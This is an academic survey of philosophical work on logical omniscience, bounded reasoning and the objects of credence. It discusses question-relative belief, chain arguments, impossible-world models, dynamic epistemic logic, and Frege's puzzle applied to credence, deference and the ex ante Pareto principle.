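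The success with Chip depends on choosing the question "Is the code 107?". Chip also has an answer to "What is the code?", and Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal show in *Idle Questions* that this is enough to bring back logical omniscience. Their argument uses a proof by Hoek, which we can apply to a bet.

1. Chip believes that the code is 107 relative to "What is the code?".
2. Somebody offers him a hundred dollars to say correctly whether it is prime. His payoffs depend only on whether the code is prime.
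3. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime. So his payoffs are also the same throughout each cell of that question, and the bet raises it.
4. In every world where the code is 107, saying "prime" is better than saying "not prime" or saying nothing. Given step 1, Chip should therefore say "prime".

One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one, as the date settles the month. On Hoek's account, anyone with a view on the larger question has a corresponding view on each of its parts. Chip must therefore also believe that 107 is a twin prime (109 is prime too) and a safe prime (it is 2 × 53 + 1, and 53 is prime). He has memorised his code and tells it to a bank teller without hesitation, so it is hard to deny that he believes it is 107.

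Yalcin's version doesn't require people to have views on the parts of a question. But "The code is prime" is a partial answer to "What is the code?", so Chip still believes it relative to that question. If we list all the three-digit primes, "Is the code on this list?" and "Is the code a three-digit prime?" are the same partition, so Chip can't answer one without answering the other.

Another of Hoek's examples has a related problem. Juliet finds a smudged note of a phone number that ends in 6300 and recognises it as Romeo's, but when she tries to call him she can dial only 212-529. Hoek allows people to hold two beliefs without combining them, unless the question one belief answers is part of the question the other answers. But whether Romeo's number ends in 6300 is part of the question what his number is. Kipper and colleagues point out that if Juliet believes the ending relative to the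 smaller question and the beginning relative to the larger one, she must believe, relative to the larger one, that the number is 212-529-6300. She should therefore be able to dial all of it.

Kipper and colleagues consider three replies. The first is that Chip lacks only a belief about the sentence "The code is prime". But if he wants to change his code to a prime number for security, he cares about the number, not an English sentence. The second is to add impossible worlds. If these include worlds in which it is 5 July but not July, the month is no longer part of the date, and the theory loses the relations between questions that it relies on. *Question-relative knowledge for minimally rational agents* (2024) attempts a compromise in which impossible worlds obey a weak logic and questions impose some order on them. The third reply is to drop the rule about parts. Hoek can't easily do this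 because, by the argument about the bet, the rule follows from his own account of how belief guides action.

### The cost of answering

Yalcin explains missed consequences by how much information it takes to represent a question. This is the number of bits needed to specify which of the question's cells is correct, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells, rounded up. Kipper and colleagues object that this is often the wrong measure of difficulty. "What is the position on the chessboard?" takes about 133 bits and "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes only one, but a player can see the position at a glance and may be unable to find the mate in an hour. Similarly, "What is the code?" takes 10 bits and "Is the code prime?" takes one, but Chip finds the 10-bit question easier.

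*Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek 2024) lists three obstacles to deduction: people may lack the concepts to ask a question, the question may be too big for them, or they may not see which question to ask. None of these seems to stop the chess player, who is already asking the right question, understands it, and needs only one bit to represent the answer. Given the rules, the position settles whether there is a forced mate, so on Hoek's account a player who knows the position has no deduction left to make.

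Whether Chip remembers his code also depends on circumstances other than the question. He might recognise it in a multiple-choice list but be unable to recall it unaided, or forget it when he is stressed or loud music is playing.

### Belief as a disposition to compute in time

Kipper and colleagues conclude that belief depends on circumstances in general, and that questions are only one kind of circumstance. On their view, to believe something is to be disposed to run an algorithm that acts on the relevant information in normal circumstances. They assess an algorithm by whether it produces good choices before time runs out, rather than by whether it answers "yes" to a sentence, which is the test used in the algorithmic logic of knowledge.

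For a sentence S, let C(S) be the set of worlds in which circumstances are normal for believing S, and let I(S) be the information on which a believer acts, again a set of worlds. A decision problem (O, t) consists of a set of options O and a time limit t. In each world v the agent has an algorithm αᵥ that chooses an option, or does nothing if it hasn't finished by t. An option b weakly dominates an option a given I(S) if b is at least as good as a in every world in I(S) and better in some. An agent believes S if and only if

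for all v in C(S), all (O, t) that the agent faces in v, and all a in O: if some b in O weakly dominates a given I(S), then αᵥ(O, t) ≠ a.

Suppose the normal circumstances for "The code is prime" include being asked whether it is prime, with two seconds to answer and a prize for being right. Given that the code is prime, "yes" dominates "no" and silence. Chip is still dividing when the time runs out, so he says nothing and doesn't count as believing that the code is prime. (Doing nothing has to be one of the options in O. Otherwise, an agent whose algorithm never finished would avoid every dominated option and count as believing everything.) The circumstances for "The code is 107" include being asked what the code is, and he can answer that at once.

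I(S) can differ from the set of worlds in which S is true. In some worlds where Chip's code is 107, the bank teller is a fraudster, and Chip would do better to give a false number. If Chip's belief is to explain why he tells the teller "107", I(S) has to include background information, such as that the teller is honest. If S is impossible, I(S) might be the information that the sentence S is true.

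Believing a sentence S can guarantee believing a sentence T only if the information I(S) is a subset of I(T) and the circumstances C(T) are a subset of C(S). Belief is not closed under entailment because two sentences can have the same information but different circumstances. In Agustín Rayo and Adam Elga's model of divided minds, by contrast, the information available under any one condition is still closed under entailment. Kipper and colleagues leave open how to extend their account to credences.

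### Explanation or redescription?

Aaron Norby, whom Chu quotes, objects that talk of fragments only restates the fact that people act on a belief in some circumstances and not in others. One could say the same about C(S). Hoek has a similar worry about any theory that ties beliefs to special conditions. If you see somebody calmly drinking tea, you infer that they don't believe it is poisoned, which you couldn't do if people often failed to act on their beliefs.

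Kipper and colleagues reply that fragility also depends on normal conditions, and that we still use it to explain why vases break. The comparison is fair only if we can say in advance which conditions are normal. We usually can for vases, but here a modeller chooses C(S) and I(S) separately for each sentence, and could choose them after seeing what Chip does. The account would then fit any behaviour, as models with impossible worlds do. The account is also very strict, since someone who gives the wrong code even once in normal circumstances, when the right one would have been better, doesn't believe that the right code is right.

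The algorithm is a better candidate for an explanation. Most people who believe that 294 is divisible by 6 also believe that it is divisible by 2, because the usual test for 6 includes a test for 2. Kipper and colleagues note that somebody who had memorised a list of multiples of 6 might believe only that 294 is divisible by 6. Similarly, if we know which divisions Chip can do in two seconds, we can predict which numbers he will recognise as prime within that time. These predictions rest on facts about how people calculate, which we can discover without first deciding what they believe.

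But the formal condition depends only on what the algorithm chooses. Someone who has memorised that 107 is prime and someone who divides quickly both satisfy it. As a definition of belief, it sorts people by their behaviour, and we have to explain that behaviour from what we know about their methods. The condition doesn't require those methods to include even the easiest inferences. Kipper and colleagues suggest adding a requirement to describe a logically competent agent, for example that the algorithm treat a conjunction as true exactly when it treats both parts as true.

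## Can a model require the obvious inferences without requiring all of them?

Kipper and colleagues would need an extra requirement to describe somebody who is competent at logic. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give the example of a man who understands the word "and". He can rationally be unsure of the answer to a hard logic puzzle, but he can't rationally be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo prove that if he has a single set of credences, no rule can forbid this mistake and every other equally obvious one while still allowing him to be unsure about the puzzle.

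### The chain argument

Let q(A) be an agent's credence in the sentence A. We don't assume that these credences obey the laws of probability. The agent respects an entailment from A to B if they are at least as confident in B as in A, that is, if q(A) ≤ q(B).

1. Suppose that the agent respects every obvious entailment.
2. Take a proof A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each sentence obviously entails the next.
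3. Then q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).
4. So q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). The agent also respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last, however long the proof is.

Chip's chain goes from "The code is 107" to "The code is prime" in five steps. The first four add to the original sentence, one at a time, that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide the code. Each step needs at most one small calculation, such as 7 × 15 = 105. If Chip has credence 0.9 in the first sentence and respects all five steps, he has credence of at least 0.9 that his code is prime. The exact choice of obvious steps doesn't matter, as long as a series of them can lead to a conclusion that isn't obvious.

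### The same problem for worlds

If anything can be true in an impossible world, the worlds that let Chip be unsure whether his code is prime also let him be unsure whether 107 is 107. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, Bjerring (2010) looks for a way to model "moderately ideal" agents, who may overlook a complicated contradiction but never an obvious one. Some of the worlds open for such an agent would be impossible, but none obviously so. In *Impossible worlds and logical omniscience*, Bjerring (2013) proves that no model can meet this demand and also satisfy certain standard conditions. Attempts to build one describe agents who are either omniscient or extremely incompetent.

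Skipper and Bjerring explain the collapse in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. Suppose that A entails B, and that some world makes A true but not B. A proof leads from A to B by simple rules. At some step, the world must make the premises true but not the conclusion, so it breaks a simple rule. A world that obeys all the simple rules therefore obeys the whole of logic. If every sentence has to be either true or false in a world, the conclusion of the broken step is false, so the world also contains an obvious contradiction. For example, a world in which Chip's code is 107 and isn't prime might make 107 divisible by 7.

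Of two older proposals, one requires too much of agents and the other too little. In 1983 Daniel Garber restricted an agent's credences to the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, and let the agent be unsure whether one sentence entails another. But the agent still has to be certain of every tautology in this small language, and some of those are too complicated for anyone to recognize. In 1967 Ian Hacking had required people to respect only the entailments they know about. Skipper and Bjerring object that people may then ignore any entailment they don't know about, however obvious it is.

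### Letting credence fall a little

A natural escape is to allow a small loss of credence at each step. Elga and Rayo don't discuss this rule, and it is only an illustration. Let e be a small number, and require that q(B) ≥ q(A) − e whenever A obviously entails B. After n steps, all that the rule guarantees is

q(Aₙ₊₁) ≥ q(A₁) − ne.

Suppose that e is 0.01 and the agent is certain of A₁. Her credence must then be at least 0.9 in a conclusion 10 steps away and at least 0.5 in one 50 steps away. At 100 steps the minimum is 0, so any credence is allowed.

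The rule stops the collapse, since it lets people be unsure of a theorem with a long proof. It also suits someone who allows for a small risk of error in each line of a calculation. But it fails for short proofs. If Chip has credence 0.9 that his code is 107, and the proof that it is prime takes five steps, the rule requires him to have credence of at least 0.85 that it is prime. In the model with three worlds, that credence was only 0.6. To allow this, we would have to raise e to 0.06. The guarantee would then run out after 17 steps, and a person could be six percentage points more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. The rule also depends on the length of the shortest chain of inferences, even if the agent hasn't found it.

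### Oversights that nobody can locate

The chain argument implies that anyone who knows the premises of a proof but not its conclusion must fail to know some trivial consequence of what they know. Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, calls such a failure an epistemic oversight. Real people must have oversights, but it seems wrong to attribute any particular one to a rational person. If she knows any given line of the proof and we ask her about the next, she will agree at once.

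Jago compares this to the sorites paradox. Taking three sweets at a party isn't greedy and taking 1,000 is, but nobody can say what the smallest greedy number is. Similarly, a person's knowledge stops somewhere in a proof, but no particular step is determinately the one where it stops. Since we should assert only what is determinately true, we can never properly say "she knows this line but not the next". According to Jago, this is why rational people seem to know all the trivial consequences of what they know, although they don't.

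Jago's formal model avoids Bjerring's collapse by letting worlds leave some sentences neither true nor false. An impossible world has a rank, which is the size of the shortest proof that it is contradictory. If "it is windy and snowing" is true in a world and "it is snowing" is false, the rank is only 2. If "A or B" and "not A" are true and B is false, it is 4. An agent can take a world seriously only if its rank is high enough, and it is vague how high that is. Wherever we draw the line, the main result holds:

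1. Suppose that an agent determinately knows some premises, and A follows trivially from them. Then A isn't false in any world open for her, because the rank of such a world would be too low.
2. A may still be neither true nor false in some of these worlds, in which case she doesn't know A.
3. But it is vague which worlds are open for her. One acceptable way to make this precise excludes the impossible worlds that leave A unsettled, and then she does know A.
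4. So it isn't determinate that she fails to know A.

The argument depends heavily on step 3. Jago's definitions make this way of drawing the line acceptable whenever A isn't false in any open world, which comes close to assuming the result. The comparison with sweets is also imperfect, because asking whether seven sweets are too many doesn't change the answer, while taking someone through a proof line by line gives her new knowledge. Jago accepts that deduction extends knowledge, but the model describes the agent at only one moment.

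### What an agent can reach in n steps

Other logicians model how an agent's knowledge or beliefs change as she reasons. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, argues that many earlier theories failed because they didn't properly separate knowledge from reasoning, and presents a logic that tracks an agent's knowledge while she reasons. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, refines this approach and adds a system that tracks the resources reasoning uses. Rasmussen, who now publishes as Mattias Skipper, worked with Bjerring on a version for all-or-nothing belief, which they call a dynamic solution and then extended to credences. Elga and Rayo regard this as the main alternative to their own solution, which gives a single agent several credence functions.

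Skipper and Bjerring say that P n-entails Q if one can derive Q from P by applying rules from a fixed list at most n times. For example, "A and B" 1-entails A, and "(A and B) and (A and B)" 1-entails "A and B". But getting from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to A takes two steps, so 1-entailment, unlike ordinary entailment, is not transitive.

In their model, an impossible world can be any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences. When an agent reasons for n steps, each impossible world open for her can gain sentences that can be inferred within n steps from those it already contains. That world's probability stays the same, and possible worlds don't change.

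The following example adds a step to one of theirs. An employee wants to ask her boss for a pay rise. She believes that if the boss is in a generous mood, the boss cycled to work, and that if the boss cycled, there is a bike in the rack. She looks at the rack and sees no bike. She gives probability 0.8 to a world that contains these two conditionals, the sentence "There is no bike in the rack" and nothing else. This world is impossible only because it is incomplete. She gives the remaining 0.2 to a possible world in which she has overlooked the bike and the boss is in a generous mood. Her only rule is modus tollens, which takes her from "if P, then Q" and "not Q" to "not P".

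| Sentence | Credence at first | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no bike in the rack | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The boss didn't cycle | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The boss isn't in a generous mood | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Skipper and Bjerring's first theorem generalises this. If A n-entails B and the agent's credence in A is x, there is some n-step process of reasoning after which her credence in B is at least x. She can also become certain of any tautology that she can prove in n steps. Skipper and Bjerring don't claim to have refuted the chain argument. Their model allows the employee to violate a one-step entailment at first, and represents her competence by the reasoning she can do next.

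This describes the employee well, but the word "some" leaves out much of the difficulty of reasoning, which is finding the right sequence of moves. If ten moves are available at each point, there are 100,000 sequences of five moves, and perhaps only one of them leads to the conclusion. The chess player who allows mate in two has missed a sequence of only a few moves.

Chip's case is also a problem for the model. He gave probability 0.3 to an impossible world in which his code is 107 and isn't prime. When he has done the divisions, this world gains the sentence "The code is prime", but it also keeps "The code is not prime", because reasoning never removes a sentence or a world. His credence that the code is prime rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while his credence that it isn't stays at 0.4. So even after proving that 107 is prime, he would pay 39 cents for the ticket on "not prime". Discarding any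 world with an open contradiction and rescaling the other probabilities would lower his credence that the code is 107 from 0.9 to about 0.86, merely because he has done some arithmetic. It would be better to move the 0.3 to the possible world in which the code is 107 and prime, but Skipper and Bjerring's model has no rule for this.

Skipper and Bjerring do repair another part of the probability theory, the definition of conditional credence. Bayesians usually define the credence in A given B as the credence in "A and B" divided by the credence in B. That makes little sense here, because "A and B" can fail to be true in an impossible world where A and B are both true. They instead add up the probabilities of the worlds where A and B are each true, and divide by the total probability of the worlds where B is true. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition. Elliott (2019), in *Impossible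 worlds and partial belief*, raises a more general difficulty for models that assign probabilities to impossible worlds. Under weak assumptions, most of the propositions one can build from possible and impossible worlds are in an important sense inexpressible.

Francesco Berto and Jago object that the dynamic model shows what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Doing nothing always counts as an n-step process, so the only credences an agent is sure to have after every such process are those she already has. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people ought to do only what they can, the model at least shows what we can't demand of them. They also doubt that a formal theory should prescribe which inferences to make, since someone who made every inference within reach would fill her mind with trivialities. The point about trivialities is fair, but it doesn't address Elga and Rayo's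 original example. Someone who is about to bet on the weather, and is more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, could correct this in one step, but the model doesn't require her to.

### Levels of effort

Computer scientists have a practical reason to limit reasoning, because programs must answer in reasonable time. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, sort beliefs into levels by how much effort it takes to confirm them. Level 0 contains, roughly, what a program can read off its information. To confirm a sentence at level 1, the program may pick a simple sentence p, assume first that p is true and then that it is false, and check that the sentence it is trying to confirm is at level 0 both times. Level 2 allows one such case split inside another, and so on.

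Suppose somebody tells the program that it is raining or snowing, and that if it is raining or snowing, the match is off. At level 0, the program doesn't conclude that the match is off. At level 1, it reaches that conclusion by considering two cases. If it is raining, the match is off. If it isn't raining, it must be snowing, so the match is still off. Most people would call this a single obvious step of modus ponens, so the levels don't always correspond to what people find easy. Klassen and colleagues say that someone still needs to compare the logic with human performance.

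The logic nevertheless requires some obvious inferences without requiring all of them. At every level, the program believes "A and B" exactly when it believes A and believes B, and it believes "not not A" exactly when it believes A. Repeating these inferences doesn't produce every logical consequence. The program fails at inferences like the one about the match, and here, contrary to Jago's view, we can say exactly where it fails. Whatever it believes at one level it also believes at all higher levels, and if its information is finite, it believes each consequence of that information at some level. For any fixed level, the program can answer in polynomial time, so the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the amount of information, provided that the information consists of lists of alternatives, each of which is a conjunction of simple sentences or their negations.

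Some logics limit a different kind of depth, the number of layers of belief about belief an agent can handle, as in "Ann knows that Bill knows that Carol knows". *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) sets such a limit and applies it to the puzzle of the muddy children, who have to work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) puts a similar limit on a planning program and proves that the program finds a plan whenever there is one within the limit. These limits don't explain Chip's problem, because it involves no beliefs about beliefs.

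### Would an ideally rational person be omniscient?

Defenders of omniscience can use the chain argument in their favour. If it is always irrational to miss a simple consequence, then a person who is never irrational misses no consequences. Dogramaci (2018) argues in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that missing a simple consequence is not always irrational.

Dogramaci distinguishes two things people might mean by "ideally rational". They may be ignoring limits on memory and speed, which makes a theory simpler but gives us no reason to believe its strange results. Or they may mean a person who never breaks a norm of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason why that person should have an unlimited memory or think infinitely fast, because no norm of rationality requires us to calculate faster, just as nobody has to count the jellybeans in every jar as fast as possible.

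David Christensen defends logical omniscience as an ideal with the example of Kelly. She is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. She is plainly irrational, and Christensen thinks that someone who avoided every mistake of this kind would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci replies with a proposal by Gilbert Harman. People shouldn't clutter their minds with consequences such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". But if they are, or ought to be, interested in a consequence of what they know, they must believe it when it follows simply or when they recognise that it follows. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, but she has no similar reason to be interested in Fermat's Last Theorem. Christensen also points out that we understand the ideal of perfect chess even though nobody plays it. Dogramaci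 answers that chess players have to make a move, whereas people can often avoid forming an opinion.

Harman's proposal explains Kelly's case, but it doesn't answer the chain argument for everyone. Suppose a mathematician knows the Peano axioms and is interested in every statement about whole numbers. She must then believe every simple consequence of the axioms, every simple consequence of those, and so on. If she never breaks the norm, she believes everything that follows from the axioms.

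Dogramaci's norms for reasoning over time suit the mathematician better. One of them says that if people are considering p and q, can know that p isn't true without q, and are less confident of q than of p, they must raise their credence in q or lower their credence in p on the basis of that knowledge. Dogramaci takes the reference to knowledge from Hacking but changes "know" to "can know", so that nobody can escape the norm by refusing to believe something obvious. People can know what follows in a simple step, but not a remote theorem whose proof they lack. The mathematician therefore has to revise her credences as she considers each line, but she never has to be certain of every theorem.

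Declan Smithies, another defender of omniscience, argues that everyone has justification to believe every logical truth, and that an ideally rational person would believe whatever she has justification to believe. Dogramaci objects that justification may permit a belief without requiring it. Smithies has also suggested that the basic norms may concern the credences people end up with, and that people have to reason only as a means of reaching those credences. Dogramaci replies that someone could arrive at the right credences by bizarre reasoning and still be irrational.

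Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues against requiring omniscience even of agents who never make mistakes in logic. Suppose Dr. Smart has written a correct proof of a logical truth, L. She then learns that somebody slipped her a drug that was likely to impair her reasoning while she wrote it. An ordinary logician should become less confident of L, since it would be dogmatic to assume that the drug had no effect. Skipper thinks the same is true of Dr. Smart even if she is infallible, because she has no reason to be certain that she is. So she should be less than certain of a logical truth. If this is right, it counts against Pettigrew's view that agents without computational limits are required to be omniscient. The argument assumes that evidence about one's own reliability can affect what one should believe about logic, which some philosophers deny.

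Smithies accepts that assumption for ordinary people but not for Dr. Smart. On his view, an ideal agent responds perfectly to the logical facts, so she should think that her proof is probably flawed but that L is certainly true. Skipper replies that she would have to consider herself lucky to have reached a true conclusion by a flawed proof. If this happened with a long series of proofs, she would have to believe in an incredible run of luck.

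Christensen agrees that Dr. Smart should become less confident, but thinks that she then falls short of an ideal. She can't at once obey logic, follow her evidence, and keep her belief about L in line with her belief about what she should believe. Skipper objects that this can't be right if people are never required to do the logically impossible, and if anyone required to do each of several things is required to do them all together. Christensen could give up the second assumption, as some philosophers do. Skipper's other objection is harder to avoid. Christensen's view doesn't explain why Dr. Smart should give up certainty about L rather than ignore her evidence, though she clearly should. If we add to the view that she should, it is no longer clear in what sense omniscience is an ideal for her.

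Skipper tentatively suggests that logic limits how people may reason but not which beliefs they may end up with. That would excuse Dr. Smart, but it would also mean that nobody is irrational merely for being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

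## Should degrees of belief attach to propositions or to ways of describing them?

A perfect logician could be unsure whether Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star. But both names refer to Venus, so if credences attach to sets of possible worlds, nobody can be more confident that Hesperus is bright than that Phosphorus is.

The philosopher David Chalmers uses such cases to argue against referentialism in "Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence" (2011). Referentialism is the view that what we believe about a thing is fixed by the thing itself and the property we ascribe to it. Neo-Russellian propositions and sets of possible worlds are both referential in this sense. Chalmers uses "objects of credence" to mean whatever a credence function assigns numbers to, as he explains in a later reply to David Braun, *Referentialism and the Objects of Credence* (2016).

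1. A rational person can have different credences in "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright".
2. A function gives each of its objects only one number. So the two sentences correspond to different objects of credence.
3. The planet and the property are the same in both cases. So they don't fix the object of credence, and referentialism about credence is false.
4. The objects of credence are also the objects of belief. So referentialism about belief is false as well.

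A neo-Russellian might deny premise 1, just as Salmon denies what people ordinarily say about Lois. Chalmers argues against this reply in *Probability and Propositions*, an earlier version of the paper, with a case about learning. Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has property P. One in ten people with P have schizophrenia, but nine in ten people with both P and another property, Q, do. So Utterson's credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is 0.1, and his credence that Jekyll has it if he has Q is 0.9. Utterson then sees that Mr Hyde has Q, but has no idea that Hyde is Jekyll. If "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" express the same proposition, Utterson has just learned that Jekyll has Q. The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalisation, makes a person's new credence equal to their old credence given what they have learned. Utterson's credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia should therefore jump to 0.9,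 though he has seen nothing that he could connect with Jekyll.

In another case, the referentialist has trouble explaining an inference that seems good. In the 1980s somebody wrote letters to Californian newspapers as "Wanda Tinasky". Suppose that the scholar Don Foster gives equal credence to two candidates, the poet Tom Hawkins and the novelist Thomas Pynchon. He then finds similarities of style that have probability 0.99 if Tinasky is Hawkins and 0.01 if not. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in Hawkins should rise from 0.5 to 0.99. But if Tinasky is Hawkins, the referentialist identifies Foster's hypothesis with the proposition that Hawkins is Hawkins. Foster was certain of that before he read the letters, so the evidence could not raise his credence in it.

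The referentialist could answer that Bayesian theory already idealises people by making them certain of all logical truths, and could also make them certain of all true identities. Chalmers replies that Foster and Utterson may be flawless reasoners. He also shows that the extra idealisation would leave people with no use for probabilities. For any sentence S, we can introduce the name "Fred" for its truth value, whatever that is. If S is true, "Fred is the value *true*" is a true identity between two names, and hence necessary. Someone certain of every true identity would therefore know whether each sentence is true.

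### Putting guises into the function

The obvious referentialist answer is that Utterson has credences under guises. A single credence function over pairs of a guise and a proposition works better than a separate function for each guise, because evidence he takes in under one guise often bears on what he thinks under another, and separate functions don't specify how. With a single function, Utterson learns a proposition under its "Hyde" guise, but his credence about Jekyll depends on that proposition under its "Jekyll" guise, so he need not change that credence.

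Chalmers argues that referentialists face a dilemma. If they leave out guises, conditionalisation gives the wrong answer. If they include them, the objects of credence are pairs that can differ even when the thing and the property are the same, which referentialism about credence denies.

Sentences may be convenient for a computer that puts prices on them, but using them instead of pairs raises a different difficulty, because people can be uncertain without words. In one of Chalmers's examples, a man stands in a hall of mirrors that contains three red balls and hundreds of reflections. He attends to a ball he sees on his left and one on his right, and wonders whether they are the same ball. His credence that they are is about one third, although he has no names for them.

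Chalmers himself attaches credences to sets of scenarios. A scenario is a possible world with a person and a time marked as "me" and "now", and it is open if we can't rule it out a priori, that is, by reasoning alone. In some open scenarios the bright object in the evening is not the one in the morning, so a person can doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. The marks are needed to model people who know every objective fact about the world but not which of two indistinguishable inhabitants they are. The theory handles Utterson well but doesn't help with Chip. Reasoning alone rules out every scenario in which 107 is not prime, so on this theory he must still be certain that it is.

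### Does the model show what belief is?

Fitts (2014), in *Chalmers on the Objects of Credence*, accepts the pairs but denies that they refute referentialism. Neo-Russellians already hold that what Lois believes depends partly on guises, and they can naturally say the same about how confident she is. According to Fitts, Chalmers conflates what makes something the proposition it is with what it takes for a person to believe it. Referentialists need a referential account only of the first.

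Chalmers also raises a technical objection to pairs in *Reply to David Braun's comments on "Probability and Propositions"*. If credences attach to sets, we can see why nobody should be more confident of a smaller set than of a larger one that contains it, but pairs of sentence-like guises and propositions have no such structure. Fitts answers that one can state the laws of probability for sentences, or associate each pair with a set of scenarios. That invites the objection that the proposition in the pair plays no role in setting the credence, since the guise alone seems to determine it. Fitts replies that Chalmers's full account of what people believe also includes something that plays no part in fixing credences, namely the things their beliefs refer to.

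Fitts (2021), in *Can Bayesianism Solve Frege's Puzzle?*, goes further and rejects step 4. A credence function models a person, and its domain, the objects it assigns numbers to, is part of the model. We could also represent the same state of mind by the amounts of mud on different regions of a Venn diagram, and nobody would infer that people have beliefs about mud. A model needs only enough objects, suitably related, to represent the differences in the person's state of mind. Fitts argues that if the referentialist had too few guises to do this for credences, there would also be too few for ordinary belief, and we could have discovered the problem without using probabilities.

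This seems right about step 4, but it doesn't refute the first three steps. In his 2016 reply, Chalmers says that Braun, who defends guises, agrees with him that referentialism about credence is false, and that much of their dispute depends on how one defines "object of belief". To predict how Utterson will bet, we have to keep track of his guises, whatever we call the thing he believes. Where nobody is confused about identities, a coarser model that ignores differences in guise may do no harm. Williamson notes in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles* that formal models usually erase such differences to gain simplicity and power.

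### One patient with two prospects

In *The objects of credence* (2024), Anna Mahtani asks what Frege's puzzle means for the many people who use credences without worrying about it. Her central claim is that credences are about objects under designators, which are names, descriptions or other expressions that pick something out. For example, Tom may be confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubt that Eric Blair is, because he doesn't know that Orwell was Blair's pen name. In *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (2024), Mahtani supports the claim with arguments about betting, omniscience and conditionalisation. She also argues that attempts to extend Salmon's view from belief to credence either concede the claim or run into serious trouble. One source of trouble is that, for Salmon, one guise is enough for belief, but if Tom's credence is 0.9 under one guise and 0.1 under the other,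 it isn't clear which number is his credence in the proposition.

A surprising consequence concerns the ex ante Pareto principle in welfare economics, which tells us not to choose a policy if another gives everyone prospects at least as good and gives somebody better ones. A person's prospects are their expected welfare, calculated with the decision-maker's credences. In *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani argues that the principle contradicts itself unless we say how to describe the people.

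Penelope, a doctor, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine that both need. The receptionist tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will come later. These are her two patients, but she doesn't know whether Alice is Ms Smith or Ms Jones, and she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of welfare, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. Penelope can give the whole dose to whoever came first, or split it.

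| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Alice has an even chance of having come first, so her prospects under the first policy are 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The same is true of Belinda. Both have better prospects than they would with half a dose, so according to the principle Penelope should not split it. But the table also describes the same two women as Ms Smith, who is certain to get the dose under the first policy, and Ms Jones, who is certain not to. Splitting the dose would be worse for Ms Smith and better for Ms Jones, so under these descriptions the principle doesn't favour either policy.

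One could declare one pair of names correct, but Mahtani objects that this would already be a moral choice. Another option is to prefer a policy if it is better for everyone under at least one set of designators. Mahtani calls this the subvaluationist reading and argues that it amounts to a version of utilitarianism. Suppose that Penelope plans to give Alice the whole dose and has tossed a coin without looking at it. Let "the favourite" stand for Alice if the coin landed heads and for Belinda if it landed tails, and let "the other" stand for whichever woman is not the favourite. The favourite and the other each have prospects of 5, so the plan is better for both of them than splitting the dose, although Belinda will certainly get nothing. Similar designators can spread any larger total evenly, so the policy with the larger expected total is preferred.

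Mahtani prefers the supervaluationist reading, on which a policy must win under every set of designators that Penelope knows to cover each person exactly once. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, thinks this is too demanding. Suppose that half a dose would do almost nothing, and that Penelope tosses a coin to decide who gets the whole dose. This seems fair, and better for each patient than half a dose. But if we call whoever loses the toss "Ms Unlucky", then Ms Unlucky would do better with half a dose, so the principle no longer supports the toss. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, accepts this and says that we can't return to the old principle, because it is incoherent. This is still a serious limitation, because whenever Penelope knows that somebody will lose by a policy, she can describe that person as "the one who loses", and the revised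 principle then can't support the policy, even if nobody knows who that person will be.

### Deferring to experts and to chances

People often adopt the credences of someone who knows more. Mahtani argues that this too depends on the designator used for that person, since Tom might defer to the same man under the name "Orwell" but not under the name "Blair". Bovens explains the resulting problem with one of Mahtani's examples, a card game. A dealer secretly gives three players the roles of "the mug", who gets a joker, "the lucky player", who gets an ace, and "the other player", who gets a joker or an ace depending on a fair coin toss. Before looking at her card, Alice has credence 1/2 that there are two aces. A player who sees a joker lowers that credence to 1/3, because jokers are twice as common when there is only one ace. A player who sees an ace raises it to 2/3.

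Alice knows that the mug, having seen a joker, has credence 1/3. The mug has all Alice's information and more. Yet Alice shouldn't lower her credence to 1/3, since the same reasoning would support adopting the lucky player's 2/3. Mahtani proposes deferring to people under a designator only if learning that the designator applied to them would leave their credence unchanged. The mug doesn't know that she is the mug. If she found out, she would realise that everything depended on the coin and go back to 1/2.

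Bovens proposes the simpler rule that Alice should average the credences of the experts she trusts. The average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2, which is the correct credence. But Mahtani points out that Alice might suspect that seeing an ace makes people slightly giddy. She would then fully trust only the mug, and under Bovens's rule she would have to adopt 1/3. This counterexample seems to refute the averaging rule as Bovens states it.

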